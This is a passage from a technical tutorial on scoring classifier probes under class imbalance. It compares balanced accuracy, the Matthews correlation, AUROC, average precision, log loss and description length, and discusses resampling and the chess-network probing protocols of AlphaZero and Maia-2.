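Their central argument is that a Matthews correlation near 1 guarantees a high TPR, TNR, precision, and share of "no" answers that are correct, while high balanced accuracy guarantees only the first two and one of the other two. In one of their examples, a classifier labels 90,000 of 100,000 positives and nine of ten negatives correctly. Balanced accuracy is 0.90, but only nine of the 10,009 "no" answers are right, and the Matthews correlation is 0.027. The example also depends on a true negative rate estimated from ten cases, a weakness that the standard error would have shown. A larger sample with the same label mix and error rates would fix this, but the "no" answers would be just as unreliable.

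They also ranked four classifiers that predict colon cancer from gene activity. The decision tree came first by the Matthews correlation, at 0.447. Naive Bayes came first by balanced accuracy, at 0.722, but last by the Matthews correlation. Neither ranking probably means much, because the dataset has only 62 people, which leaves about 12 in each test set, and all four balanced accuracies were between 0.695 and 0.722. Chicco and colleagues state that they left sampling uncertainty out of the comparison.

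Ferrer objects to the factor that separates the Matthews correlation from J. When two classifiers have the same positive J, the Matthews correlation is higher for the one with more lopsided answers, even on balanced data. With 500 positives and 500 negatives, a classifier that makes 125 errors of each kind has a J and a Matthews correlation of 0.50. One that makes 250 errors, all of the same kind, has the same J but a Matthews correlation of 0.58. Ferrer sees no reason to reward this, since giving one answer more often is neither good nor bad in itself. The lopsided classifier may well have a badly chosen threshold.

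Collot and colleagues defend balanced accuracy for choosing between judges. They simulated 100,000 choices among three judges with random error rates, each time using 800 labelled examples to pick the judge that would best rank five language models. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulation left out the Matthews correlation, so it doesn't show whether balanced accuracy is the better of the two. It also tested the task Youden's J is suited to, which is ranking models by how often they do something.

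In one of their real cases, two judges look for safety violations, which make up 8.3% of 1,000 examples. Judge A has higher recall (0.76 against 0.57), and judge B has higher precision (0.41 against 0.32). A scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75), while B scores higher on accuracy, F1 and macro F1. Their Matthews correlations, calculated from the published counts, are nearly equal, at 0.427 for A and 0.423 for B.

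Some of the support for the Matthews correlation comes from its reputation. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide, says that it is often regarded as particularly informative on imbalanced data. *Never mind the metrics -- what about the uncertainty?* (2022) traced the wording of a similar claim, that the measure is "generally regarded" as balanced, to anonymous edits on Wikipedia. The mathematical argument for the measure is sound, but this origin is a reason not to count repetitions of the claim as evidence.

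*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to metrics for image analysis, treats balanced accuracy, the Matthews correlation and normalised expected cost as alternatives to accuracy. It points out that all three give a fixed score to a classifier that always predicts the most common class. Which one to use depends on whether the researcher wants the score to reflect the test set's base rate.

In most probing studies, the base rate reflects how the researcher sampled and filtered the positions. Chicco and colleagues acknowledge that the Matthews correlation can mislead when base rates differ. They compare a classifier that labels 70% of each class correctly on balanced data with one that labels 80% of each class correctly on data with 5% positives. The Matthews correlation is 0.4 for the first and 0.3 for the second, so the worse classifier scores higher. They recommend J for comparing results across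 datasets and for measuring how far a classifier is from guessing.

Balanced accuracy, with a threshold chosen on validation data, is therefore the better choice for comparing layers, concepts or networks. The Matthews correlation is more useful when the test set has the same label mix as the data the probe will be used on, because it then falls if the probe's "yes" answers are unreliable. Precision and recall show the same problem more directly. *CARE* (2026), a study of reasoning from conflicting evidence, reports both balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation, along with the geometric mean of TPR and TNR, which is 0 for any classifier that always gives the same answer. A probing paper can easily also report the threshold and the number of true and false positives and negatives for each concept, so that readers can calculate every score in the table above.

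## Scores that do not depend on one threshold

In the example with two normal distributions, moving the threshold changed balanced accuracy from 50.3% to 69.1%. AUROC and average precision do not depend on a threshold because they use only how a probe ranks the test examples. Log loss does not either, because it scores the probe's probabilities directly.

### The ROC curve and AUROC

Suppose a probe for detecting check assigns scores to ten chess positions, three of which are in check. The table lists the positions from highest score to lowest. Each row shows the probe's rates if it answers "yes" for that position and every position above it.

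| Rank | In check? | TPR (recall) | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | no | 33% | 14% | 50% |
| 3 | yes | 67% | 14% | 67% |
| 4 | no | 67% | 29% | 50% |
| 5 | no | 67% | 43% | 40% |
| 6 | yes | 100% | 43% | 50% |
| 7 | no | 100% | 57% | 43% |
| 8 | no | 100% | 71% | 38% |
| 9 | no | 100% | 86% | 33% |
| 10 | no | 100% | 100% | 30% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR. It starts at zero on both axes, at a threshold so high that the probe never answers "yes". As the threshold moves down the list, the curve rises by a third at each check and moves right by a seventh at each other position. A random ranking follows the diagonal on average, and a point's height above the diagonal is Youden's J at that threshold.

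AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the fraction of pairs, each with one check and one other position, in which the check ranks higher. Three checks and seven other positions make 21 pairs. The check at rank 1 outranks all seven others, the one at rank 3 outranks six, and the one at rank 6 outranks four. The total is 17, so AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81. A tied pair counts as half.

For $P$ positives with scores $s_i$ and $N$ negatives with scores $s_j$, the count is

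$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{PN}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j]$$

Each term is 1 if the positive outranks the negative and 0 otherwise. Every term has the same expected value, so their average also has that expected value for any $P$ and $N$. This is why AUROC stayed at 0.76 under both label mixes in the two-normals example.

The base rate does affect the noise in the estimate. In that example, the standard error on a test set of 1,000 independent examples is about 0.015 if 500 are positive and 0.034 if only 50 are.

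This result requires each class to keep the same distribution of scores. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues tested this condition in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (2024), using a model that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to their target. Adding randomly chosen negatives left AUROC unchanged on average. Adding copies of the lowest-scoring negative raised it, because the new examples were easy to distinguish from positives.

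Opening positions could have the same effect on a probe for check. Suppose its AUROC is 0.80 on positions after move ten, and a researcher doubles the number of negatives by adding opening positions that the probe ranks below every check. The AUROC is still 0.80 on half of the pairs of a check and a non-check, but it is 1.00 on the other half, so the overall figure rises to 0.90 even though the probe is no better at detecting check after move ten.

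### What AUROC averages over

AUROC is also the average TPR over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%, weighted equally. Half of the weight falls on thresholds at which the probe flags more than half of the negatives. At a base rate of 5% and an FPR of 50%, even a probe that found every positive would have a precision below 10%.

Two probes can therefore have the same AUROC but very different results among their highest-scoring examples. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) simulated two such classifiers, one with good "early retrieval" (many positives near the top of the ranking) and one with poor. The recall figures below follow from their score distributions.

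| | Poor early retrieval | Good early retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recall at an FPR of 1% | 4% | 32% |
| Recall at an FPR of 10% | 34% | 56% |
| Recall at an FPR of 50% | 94% | 84% |

The curves cross at an FPR of about 28%. Anyone checking the flagged examples by hand would much prefer the second classifier, but AUROC doesn't distinguish between them.

### Precision-recall curves and average precision

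The precision-recall curve uses the same ranked list but plots precision against recall. Average precision summarises the curve as the mean of the precision at each positive's rank, and it closely approximates the area under the curve (AUPRC). In the list of ten positions, precision is 1/1 at the first check, 2/3 at the second and 3/6 at the third, so average precision is 0.72.

Unlike AUROC, average precision falls as negatives become more common. If the list held ten copies of each negative, the base rate would drop from 30% to 4%. AUROC would still be 17/21, but precision at the three checks would be 1/1, 2/12 and 3/33, and average precision would fall from 0.72 to 0.42.

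A random ranking has an expected average precision of about π, because any stretch of the list contains positives in roughly the overall proportion. In small samples the expected value is higher. For a random order of $n$ examples with $P$ positives, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[H_n + \frac{P-1}{n-1}\,(n-H_n)\right], \qquad H_n = 1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{n}$$

For ten positions with three checks, this gives 0.45, well above the base rate of 0.30, so the 0.72 is less impressive than it seems. For 10,000 positions with 100 positives, it gives 0.011, close to the base rate π of 0.01.

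An average precision of 0.30 is a strong result at a base rate of 1%, where it is about 30 times the random level. At a base rate of 50%, it is about the lowest possible score, because even a ranking that put every negative above every positive would score about 0.31 on a large balanced set.

Subtracting the base rate π from average precision, or dividing by it, does not make scores comparable across base rates. The classifier with good early retrieval has an average precision of 0.84 at a base rate of 50%, 0.51 at 9% and 0.26 at 1%, although its score distributions are the same in all three cases. Subtracting the base rate gives 0.34, 0.42 and 0.25, while dividing by it gives 1.7, 5.6 and 26. Richardson and colleagues tried both corrections in simulations, as well as a rescaling between the random level and 1. None removed the effect of the base rate, because the size of that effect depends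 on the shape of the classifier's curve.

### The dispute over imbalanced data

Saito and Rehmsmeier argued that ROC plots can mislead readers when positives are rare. At one threshold, their classifier with poor early retrieval finds half of 1,000 positives at a false positive rate of 16%. That rate produces 160 false positives with 1,000 negatives and 1,600 with 10,000. Precision falls from about 75% to 25%, but the point on the ROC curve does not move. They found that 22 of 33 genome studies with imbalanced data used ROC curves and only four used precision-recall curves.

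They also compared five programs that search for microRNA genes in a worm's genome, using 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, compared with 0.772 for MiRFinder. But MiRFinder had a larger area under the precision-recall curve, 0.106 compared with 0.054 for RNAmicro. A random ranking would have an area of about 0.008, so both programs did better than chance.

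McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, deny that imbalance is a reason to prefer the precision-recall area. They write the two areas in the same form:

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\left[\text{FPR}(t)\right]$$

$$\text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score}>t)}\right]$$

In both lines, $t$ is the score of a randomly chosen positive. The second line divides each false positive rate by the share of all examples that score above $t$. That share is small near the top of the ranking, so false positives there have a larger weight.

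The list of ten positions shows the effect of this weighting. A negative is directly above a check at ranks 2 and 3, and again at ranks 5 and 6. Swapping either pair adds one correctly ordered pair, which raises AUROC by 1/21, or 0.048. But swapping ranks 2 and 3 raises average precision by 0.11, while swapping ranks 5 and 6 raises it by only 0.03. McDermott and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general. They conclude that the choice between the two scores should depend on whether mistakes near the top matter more, rather than only on how rare positives are.

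The weighting can also favour groups in which positives are common. In a simulation with base rates of 5% and 1% in two groups, McDermott and colleagues repeatedly altered a ranking and kept the changes that most improved either AUROC or AUPRC. Selecting by AUROC helped both groups about equally, while selecting by AUPRC mainly helped the group with more positives and, in the more realistic version of the simulation, made the ranking within the other group worse. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar base rates and closer to the theory where the base rates differed more. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate in the rarer group and that positives there are extremely rare.

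A chess dataset has such groups too. In the invented audit, check was ten times as common in the late game as in the opening. Choosing a layer by average precision would tend to favor layers that rank late positions better.

McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed AUPRC is preferable when labels are imbalanced. Of these, 167 gave no citation for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it.

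Richardson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by simulating classifiers at class ratios of 1:1, 1:9 and 1:99. AUROC stayed constant while the precision-recall area changed drastically. In response to Saito and Rehmsmeier, they point out that precision is determined by TPR, FPR and the base rate, so a reader who knows the base rate can calculate precision from the ROC curve. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) adds that the precision-recall area is usually lower than AUROC because the two measure different things, so a gap between them doesn't mean that AUROC is inflated. It also warns against treating the rarity of a class as a measure of how serious an error is.

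The older recommendation to use AUPRC when positives are rare remains common. *Graph Neural Networks in Multi-Omics Cancer Research* (2025), a survey, repeats it, and *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) selects the probe with the highest AUPRC on validation data. That comparison is fair because all the candidate probes are scored on the same label mix. AUPRC is a good choice there if users care most about the top-ranked scans, but the rarity of abnormalities is not enough reason to choose it.

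For probing, AUROC is the better score for comparing concepts or datasets with different base rates, provided the negatives are similarly difficult. Average precision is useful for comparing probes on one test set when the top of the ranking matters most. A paper that reports average precision should always give the base rate π.

### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

A researcher who knows how many false alarms are acceptable doesn't need an average over the whole curve. Recall at a fixed false positive rate $u$ is the highest recall that any threshold allows without exceeding that rate:

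$$\text{recall at } u = \max_{t:\ \text{FPR}(t)\le u} \text{TPR}(t)$$

In the list of ten positions, a 15% limit on the false positive rate allows one false alarm, and recall at that limit is 67%. This recall is the height of the ROC curve at the limit, so its population value doesn't depend on the base rate if each class's score distribution stays fixed. It also distinguishes the two simulated classifiers that AUROC could not.

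Choosing a sensible limit on the FPR requires knowing the base rate. For checkmate in the cur.at games, an FPR of 1% means about 100 false alarms for every three checkmates. For this reason, *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the ROC area in applications that must limit the share of false detections.

Strict FPR limits also require many negatives. With 950 negatives, a 1% limit allows nine false alarms, so the threshold depends on a few high-scoring positions, perhaps from only a few games. A threshold with an observed FPR of 1% could easily have a true FPR from 0.4% to 1.6%. As with balanced accuracy, the researcher should set the threshold on validation data and report both rates on the test set.

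Richardson and colleagues recommend the partial AUROC as a compromise. It uses only the part of the curve up to a maximum FPR. They compared a trained antibody model with a baseline that used only how often each position binds. The full AUROCs were 0.89 and 0.87, a gap of 0.02, which grew to 0.07 with a maximum FPR of 10%. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* objects that a partial area can no longer be read as the chance of ranking a random positive above a random negative. Recall at a stated FPR is easier to interpret but noisier, because it uses only one point on the curve.

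### Log loss against label entropy

The ranking scores ignore the size of a probe's probabilities. Log loss uses them, by averaging the surprise at the correct labels:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label of example $i$. The loss is in bits, and it is 0 if the probe assigns every correct label a probability of 1.

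The natural baseline is a probe that ignores the activations and always outputs the base rate. Its loss is the entropy of the labels:

$$H(\pi) = -\pi\log_2\pi - (1-\pi)\log_2(1-\pi)$$

At a base rate of 5%, a probe can therefore explain at most 0.286 bits, compared with 1 bit for balanced labels. The share explained is

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{loss}}{H(\pi)}$$

The table shows this for the two-normals example. The three probes rank the examples identically, so they all have an AUROC of 0.76.

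| Labels used to fit the probe | Labels in the test set | Loss (bits) | Entropy (bits) | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Balanced | 0.839 | 1 | 16% |
| 5% positive | 5% positive | 0.253 | 0.286 | 12% |
| Balanced | 5% positive | 0.839 | 0.286 | −193% |

The probe in the second row is only a hundredth of a point more accurate than the constant answer "no", yet it explains 12% of the entropy, as measured by log loss. The share explained also depends on the base rate, since the same separation between classes gives 16% on balanced data.

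A low or negative share can come from distorted probabilities as well as from uninformative activations, as the last row shows. This probe's probabilities reflect a base rate of 50%, so they are far too high for the test set, and the probe does much worse than the constant base rate. Subtracting ln 19 from its constant term $b$ would bring the share explained back to 12%. Comparing the share with AUROC helps to tell the two causes apart. A single error can also have a large effect, since giving the correct label a probability of one in a million adds about 20 bits to the total, as much as the entropy of 70 positions at a base rate of 5%.

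### Description length

Log loss is also part of the description length that Voita and Titov use in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. If the sender and receiver of the labels already share a probe, sending the labels takes as many bits as the probe's total log loss. The other part of the description length is the number of bits needed to convey the probe.

One method, the online code, pays this cost indirectly:

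1. Send the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, at 1 bit per yes/no label.
2. Have both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Use its probabilities to send the next block, up to 0.2% of the data, at a cost equal to its log loss on that block.
4. Retrain on everything sent so far and continue with larger blocks until all the labels have arrived.

The online code is short if the probe learns the task from few examples. On ELMo's word-embedding layer, a probe was more accurate on random control tags (96.3%) than on real part-of-speech tags (93.7%), but the online code was shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits) than for the control tags (302 kilobits).

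The paper's tables report compression relative to a uniform code, which uses 1 bit for every yes/no label regardless of the base rate. This inflates the scores of rare concepts. At a base rate of 5%, a code that uses only the label frequencies already compresses the labels 3.5-fold, and for checkmate in the cur.at games it would compress them about 230-fold. Comparing the code length with the label entropy removes this inflation. Voita and Titov show that the expected saving relative to the entropy cannot exceed the mutual information between activations and labels, so a positive saving is evidence that the activations are informative.

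The difference affects one of their tasks, deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The online code compressed the labels 4.0-fold with a layer of the trained ELMo and 3.1-fold when ELMo's weights were random. In the GPT-2 experiments, the majority baseline for this task was 78.33%. If the training labels have the same mix, their entropy is 0.75 bits per label, and compression relative to that entropy is about 3.0-fold for the trained model and 2.3-fold for the random one.

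Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, question whether description-length probes are necessary for large datasets. Across 17 datasets, they removed test examples that a probe could answer by memorising training labels, and for the phrase task they balanced the test labels instead. Ordinary accuracy then separated trained from random networks in most cases. On the balanced phrase task, a nonlinear probe scored 85.9% on the language model BERT and 73.1% on a random copy. They add that for simple probes and large datasets, the standard estimate of the number of bits needed to describe a probe depends only on its number of parameters and the number of examples, which are the same for trained and random networks. That argument is weaker for large nonlinear probes, such as the probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units in the control-tag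 experiment.

### A language model that decides when to speak

In Mendi and Bent's *Why2Speak*, the language model Qwen3-8B reads part of a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is right in about 13% of cases, so always predicting silence is about 87% accurate. *Why2Speak* therefore uses AUROC as its main score for probes that predict the decision from the model's activations before and after it writes out its reasoning.

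AUROC removed the advantage of the majority answer, but a probe could still separate the two classes by recognising the type of conversation. Many of the silent examples came from ordinary background dialogue, while the examples that called for speaking came from specially constructed scenarios. Mendi and Bent therefore repeated the test within families of similar scenarios. They also trained a logistic regression on the words of the input as a text-only baseline, and chose the layer for each probe without using the test data.

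With these controls, the probe on activations from before the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.664, barely above the text-only baseline of 0.631. AUROC was still between 0.64 and 0.68 three quarters of the way through the reasoning and was 0.976 after it, so the decision seems to become readable only near the end. The evidence is limited to 196 examples and four points in the reasoning, and a probe at the end may be detecting a conclusion the model has already written down. On complete conversations instead of short reconstructed ones, activations from before the reasoning did contain a modest signal beyond the text.

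The study also used AUROC to test whether the model's own decisions had lost information or only shifted in threshold. After fine-tuning on data in which half the examples called for speaking, the model's macro F1 fell from 0.536 to 0.357, while its AUROC was 0.637 before and 0.66 after. Mendi and Bent conclude that the model had mainly become too ready to speak. The 95% interval for the second AUROC runs from 0.58 to 0.74, so a moderate change in either direction remains possible. The different label mix can't explain the whole fall in macro F1, because fine-tuning on data with the natural 13% of speaking examples also lowered it, to 0.455.

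## Balancing the dataset or weighting the examples

Balancing a probe's training set makes the probe answer "yes" more often than the natural base rate justifies. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on data with equal numbers of both answers had a similar effect, and the model spoke too often. Researchers still balance datasets for two reasons. A balanced training set stops a probe for a rare concept from answering "no" almost every time, and a balanced test set makes accuracy easy to interpret because any constant answer scores 50%.

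The label mix can be chosen separately for the training and test sets. The training mix changes the fitted probe, mainly through its constant $b$, while the test mix only changes what the probe's accuracy, precision or F1 means. If a paper states only that "the data were balanced", the reader can't tell which majority baseline applies.

Balancing the test set is rarely necessary. Balanced accuracy on a natural test set estimates the same quantity as plain accuracy on a balanced one, without discarding any negatives. For the invented probe with a TPR of 80% and a TNR of 95%, tested on 500 positives, cutting the negatives from 9,500 to 500 raises the standard error of balanced accuracy only from 0.9 points to 1.0. But 500 negatives are too few to measure recall at a strict false positive rate.

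### Four ways to change the training mix

**Downsampling** keeps every positive and a random sample of the negatives, usually one negative for each positive. A million positions at a base rate of 1% contain 10,000 positives, so downsampling keeps 20,000 positions and discards the other 98%.

The loss is smaller than it sounds, because the positives were already the limiting factor. Suppose the activations vary equally within both classes, with variance $\sigma^2$ along some direction. The estimated difference between the class means then has variance

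$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

With 10,000 positives, this variance is $1.01\sigma^2/10{,}000$ with all the negatives and $2\sigma^2/10{,}000$ after downsampling. Discarding 980,000 negatives reduces precision about as much as discarding half of the positives would. Keeping four negatives for each positive lowers the variance to $1.25\sigma^2/10{,}000$ and needs only 50,000 positions.

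Downsampling also saves a lot of computation and storage. In chess, a program can label every position first, and the researcher then runs the network only on the selected ones. One layer of the AlphaZero network produces 16,384 activations per position. At four bytes per activation, storing that layer takes about 66 gigabytes for a million positions and 1.3 gigabytes for 20,000. Downsampling works badly when positives are very scarce. With only fifty positives, a balanced dataset has only fifty negatives, which can't represent the variety of positions without a check. The probe then depends heavily on which negatives the researcher drew, and refitting it on several draws shows how much the results vary.

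**Oversampling** repeats the positives until the classes are equal. In the same example, each positive would appear 99 times, which adds computation but no information. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), which re-evaluates published clinical prediction tasks, warns that repeated exposure to identical examples can increase overfitting. Oversampling before splitting the data is more damaging, because copies of one position then end up in both the training and test sets, and memorising them raises the probe's test score. The researcher should split the data by game first and resample only the training set.

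**Class weights** achieve the same balance without copies, by multiplying the loss on each positive by a factor $a$:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_i \left[a\,y_i\ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right], \qquad a = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

Here $y_i$ is the label and $p_i$ the probe's output. At a base rate of 1%, $a$ is 99. Giving each positive a weight of 99 produces the same fit as including it 99 times, if the penalty on large probe weights is also the same. Examples wrongly labelled positive also count 99 times, which matters more for human annotations than for labels computed from the rules of chess. Example weights can have little effect when there are thousands of activations and few positions, because some plane often separates the training classes perfectly. Without a penalty, the fit can then push the loss on every example towards zero, whatever the example weights.

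**New positives** can come from more data or from a generator. Labelling more human games is the safest option when more are available. The best-known generator is SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique), which places new examples at random points on the line between a positive and one of its nearest positive neighbours. *Tipping the Balance* notes that this can produce unrealistic combinations in clinical records, for instance by interpolating between categories. Likewise, the midpoint between two activation vectors may be a vector that no chess position produces. SMOTE also adds little for a linear probe, because the probe's raw score for a synthetic example lies between its scores for the two originals.

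### The AlphaZero protocol

McGrath and colleagues established the balanced protocol that several later chess studies adapted. They asked whether the network in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself, had acquired human concepts.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" drew 100,000 games at random from the ChessBase archive of human games, computed the concepts and the network's activations for every position, and removed duplicates. For numerical concepts, such as the evaluation of a position by the chess program Stockfish 8, it sampled 100,000 positions for training and 30,000 each for validation and testing. For yes/no concepts, it balanced the labels in all three sets.

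Balancing limited the amount of data for rare concepts, so the training sets for yes/no concepts ranged from 50,363 to 100,000 positions. The smallest set has an odd number of positions, so its two classes can't have been exactly equal, perhaps because the researchers balanced the data before splitting it at random. A hundred thousand games contain roughly eight million positions, so a concept with only about 25,000 positive training examples probably held in 1% of positions or fewer.

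Using human games also kept the test set fixed across checkpoints. Positions from AlphaZero's own games would have changed as its style changed during training.

McGrath and colleagues fitted a logistic probe for each yes/no concept at all 20 layers and at many checkpoints across a million training steps. A penalty pushed most of each probe's weights to zero. The preprint describes two controls. One fits the same probe to the raw input. The other replaces the concept with random numbers from a normal distribution, which tests the numerical probes more directly than the yes/no ones. The journal version uses random labels, on which the probes score zero everywhere, and adds the untrained network at step 0 as a baseline.

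Many concepts became much easier to read at around 32,000 training steps. Accuracy kept rising with depth for the concept that the opponent could give checkmate on the next move, which suggests that the network worked out some of the opponent's replies. A few concepts, mostly about pawns, stayed near zero. Since the data were balanced, rarity in the test set can't explain those low scores. The researchers suggest that the penalty may have hurt pawn concepts more, because there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces.

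### The score 2 × accuracy − 1

McGrath and colleagues intended their score for yes/no concepts to run from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect probe. The formula in the preprint is

$$s = 2\sum_{m}\delta_m - 1$$

where $\delta_m$ is 1 if the probe labels test position $m$ correctly and 0 otherwise. This omits the division by the number of test positions, $M$. As printed, a perfect probe on 30,000 positions would score 59,999. The intended formula is clearly

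$$s = \frac{2}{M}\sum_{m}\delta_m - 1 = 2\cdot\text{accuracy} - 1$$

The journal version has no formula. It describes the score as the fraction of correct predictions, normalised so that 50% accuracy gives zero.

On balanced data, the score equals Youden's J, but on imbalanced data it doesn't correct for chance. A constant "no" has an accuracy of $1-\pi$, so it scores $2(1-\pi)-1 = 1-2\pi$, which is 0.90 at a base rate of 5% and 0.98 at 1%. The hypothetical probe with a TPR of 80% and a TNR of 95% scores 0.75 on balanced data. At a base rate of 5% it scores 0.885, which is higher but still below the 0.90 for a constant "no". Random labels would also fail as a control at that base rate, because a probe trained on 5% random positives would score about 0.90 without learning anything.

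Anyone who reuses the formula therefore has to balance the test set as well, or replace the formula with J. A reader of the journal version could miss this, since it also describes the training set as naturally occurring chess positions. The positions did occur naturally, but the researchers set the proportions of the yes/no labels.

### Balanced self-play and an unbalanced test set

Hammersborg and Strümke adapted the method to small boards in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, training one network on a 4×5 board and another on a 6×6 board. They generated positions by letting saved checkpoints of their networks play one another. They labelled a 10% sample of the positions and continued until each of four concepts had 250,000 positives and 250,000 negatives.

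Generating games removes the limit that rare concepts placed on the AlphaZero data, but rarer concepts require more generated positions. At a base rate of 1%, finding 250,000 positives takes 25 million sampled positions, which means generating 250 million. The positions also depend on which networks play, so Hammersborg and Strümke used many checkpoints and added noise to the choice of moves to avoid favouring any one network. They warn that subtleties of synthetic data could interfere with probing when a simulation doesn't resemble the situations a network will encounter in practice.

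They used 80% of each dataset for fitting and 20% for validation, but they don't mention removing duplicates or keeping all positions from a game in the same split. Many positions probably recur on a 4×5 board, so repetition may have raised some validation scores. A check with random labels gave scores of about zero in every layer, as expected on balanced data.

Their formula for the score has a different misprint. It averages the signed differences between predictions and labels, so a false positive (+1) cancels a false negative (−1). As printed, the formula would give a perfect probe a score of −1. Their plots show the usual scale, so they probably computed the score correctly.

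The developers of *Maia-2*, who took 500,000 positions from Lichess games of December 2023, balanced only the training side.

| | Source of positions | Training labels | Test labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | Human games | Balanced | Balanced | 2 × accuracy − 1 |
| Hammersborg and Strümke | Self-play | Balanced | Balanced | 2 × accuracy − 1 |
| *Maia-2* | Human games | Downsampled | Natural | Macro F1 |

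The first two protocols give scores that readers can compare across concepts. The third tests the probe at frequencies that occur in real games, but its macro F1 depends on the base rate. *Maia-2* mainly compares the same concept across skill levels, varying the skill setting for a given position, so this dependence does little harm there.

### Matching negatives to positives

Positives and negatives can still differ in other ways after their numbers are balanced. In the invented audit of 1,000 games, check was ten times as common in the late game as in the opening. The table shows the results of keeping all 3,500 checks and adding 3,500 positions without a check, drawn either at random or in the same proportions from each phase of the game as the checks.

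| Moves | Checks | Random negatives | Matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 200 | 1,042 | 200 |
| 11–25 | 1,000 | 1,368 | 1,000 |
| 26 onwards | 2,300 | 1,090 | 2,300 |

With random negatives, the rule "answer yes from move 26 onwards" is 67.3% accurate (65.7% on checks and 68.9% on other positions). A probe that had learned only the stage of the game would therefore seem to detect check. With matched negatives, the same rule is 50% accurate.

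A held-out test set doesn't reveal whether a probe is detecting the concept or a confounder, a feature that tends to occur with the concept. McGrath and colleagues point out that the two tend to occur together in new positions too, so the probe's score stays high.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) probed language models on 113 yes/no tasks, with balanced classes in their standard setting. One task was to distinguish human text from ChatGPT text. A single feature that was active mainly on punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82 on this task, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often ended in a space. On three news-topic tasks, a feature that the researchers traced to text length reached about 0.99.

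A researcher can match chess positions in four steps:

1. Choose the features to match, such as the move number and the pieces left on the board.
2. Sort the positives into groups by these features.
3. Draw the same number of negatives for each group, from games in the same part of the data split.
4. Fit a classifier on the matching features alone. If it scores well above 50% on held-out positions, the groups are too broad.

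For pins, matching on the number of queens, rooks and bishops makes sense, since only these pieces can pin. Matching goes too far if it includes the concept itself or something close to it. If every negative example also had an enemy piece in line with the king, a low score might mean only that the probe can't tell pins from other alignments.

Some positive examples have no matching negatives. In chess, both sides have castling rights at the start of every game, so the earliest positions are all positive and the researcher has to drop them. The rules also link some concepts. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to its king, where removing the queen to end the threat of its capture would put the king in check.

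### Restoring the natural frequencies

A balanced probe's output is a probability for a world in which half of all positions have the concept. Bayes' rule shows how to convert it. The odds that a position is positive equal the odds before looking at the activations, multiplied by how much more likely those activations are for a positive than for a negative. In logarithms,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \ln\frac{P(h\mid\text{positive})}{P(h\mid\text{negative})}$$

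In balanced data the first term on the right is zero, so the probe learns only the second. To restore the natural frequencies, the researcher adds $\ln(\pi/(1-\pi))$ to the probe's constant $b$. If the training set had some other share of positives, $\pi_t$, the amount to add is

$$\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} - \ln\frac{\pi_t}{1-\pi_t}$$

If the base rate is 5%, we correct the output of a probe trained on balanced data by adding ln(0.05/0.95) ≈ −2.94 to its log-odds. An output of 0.95 has log-odds of +2.94, so the corrected probability is 0.50.

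| Output of the balanced probe | Corrected, π = 5% | Corrected, π = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The correction leaves the order of the positions unchanged, so AUROC and average precision stay the same. It has the same effect on yes/no answers as raising the threshold on the original output from 0.50 to 0.95. It can change F1 a lot, which matters for protocols like that of *Maia-2*. For example, an idealised probe might have two normally distributed classes with means three standard deviations apart and be tested at a base rate of 1%. With the balanced threshold, it finds 93% of the positives, but seven out of eight "yes" answers are wrong and its macro F1 is 0.59. After the correction, it finds only 49% of the positives, but its macro F1 is 0.80. A low macro F1 from a balanced probe may therefore be due more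 to the threshold than to the layer.

The derivation requires each class to have the same distribution of activations in the training set as in the natural data. Random downsampling, oversampling and class weights satisfy this. Matched negatives don't, because the researcher has changed which negatives the probe sees. With matched negatives, each group needs a separate correction that uses the base rate within that group. In the invented audit, an output of 0.95 would be corrected to 0.16 in the first ten moves, 0.42 in moves 11–25 and 0.68 after move 25.

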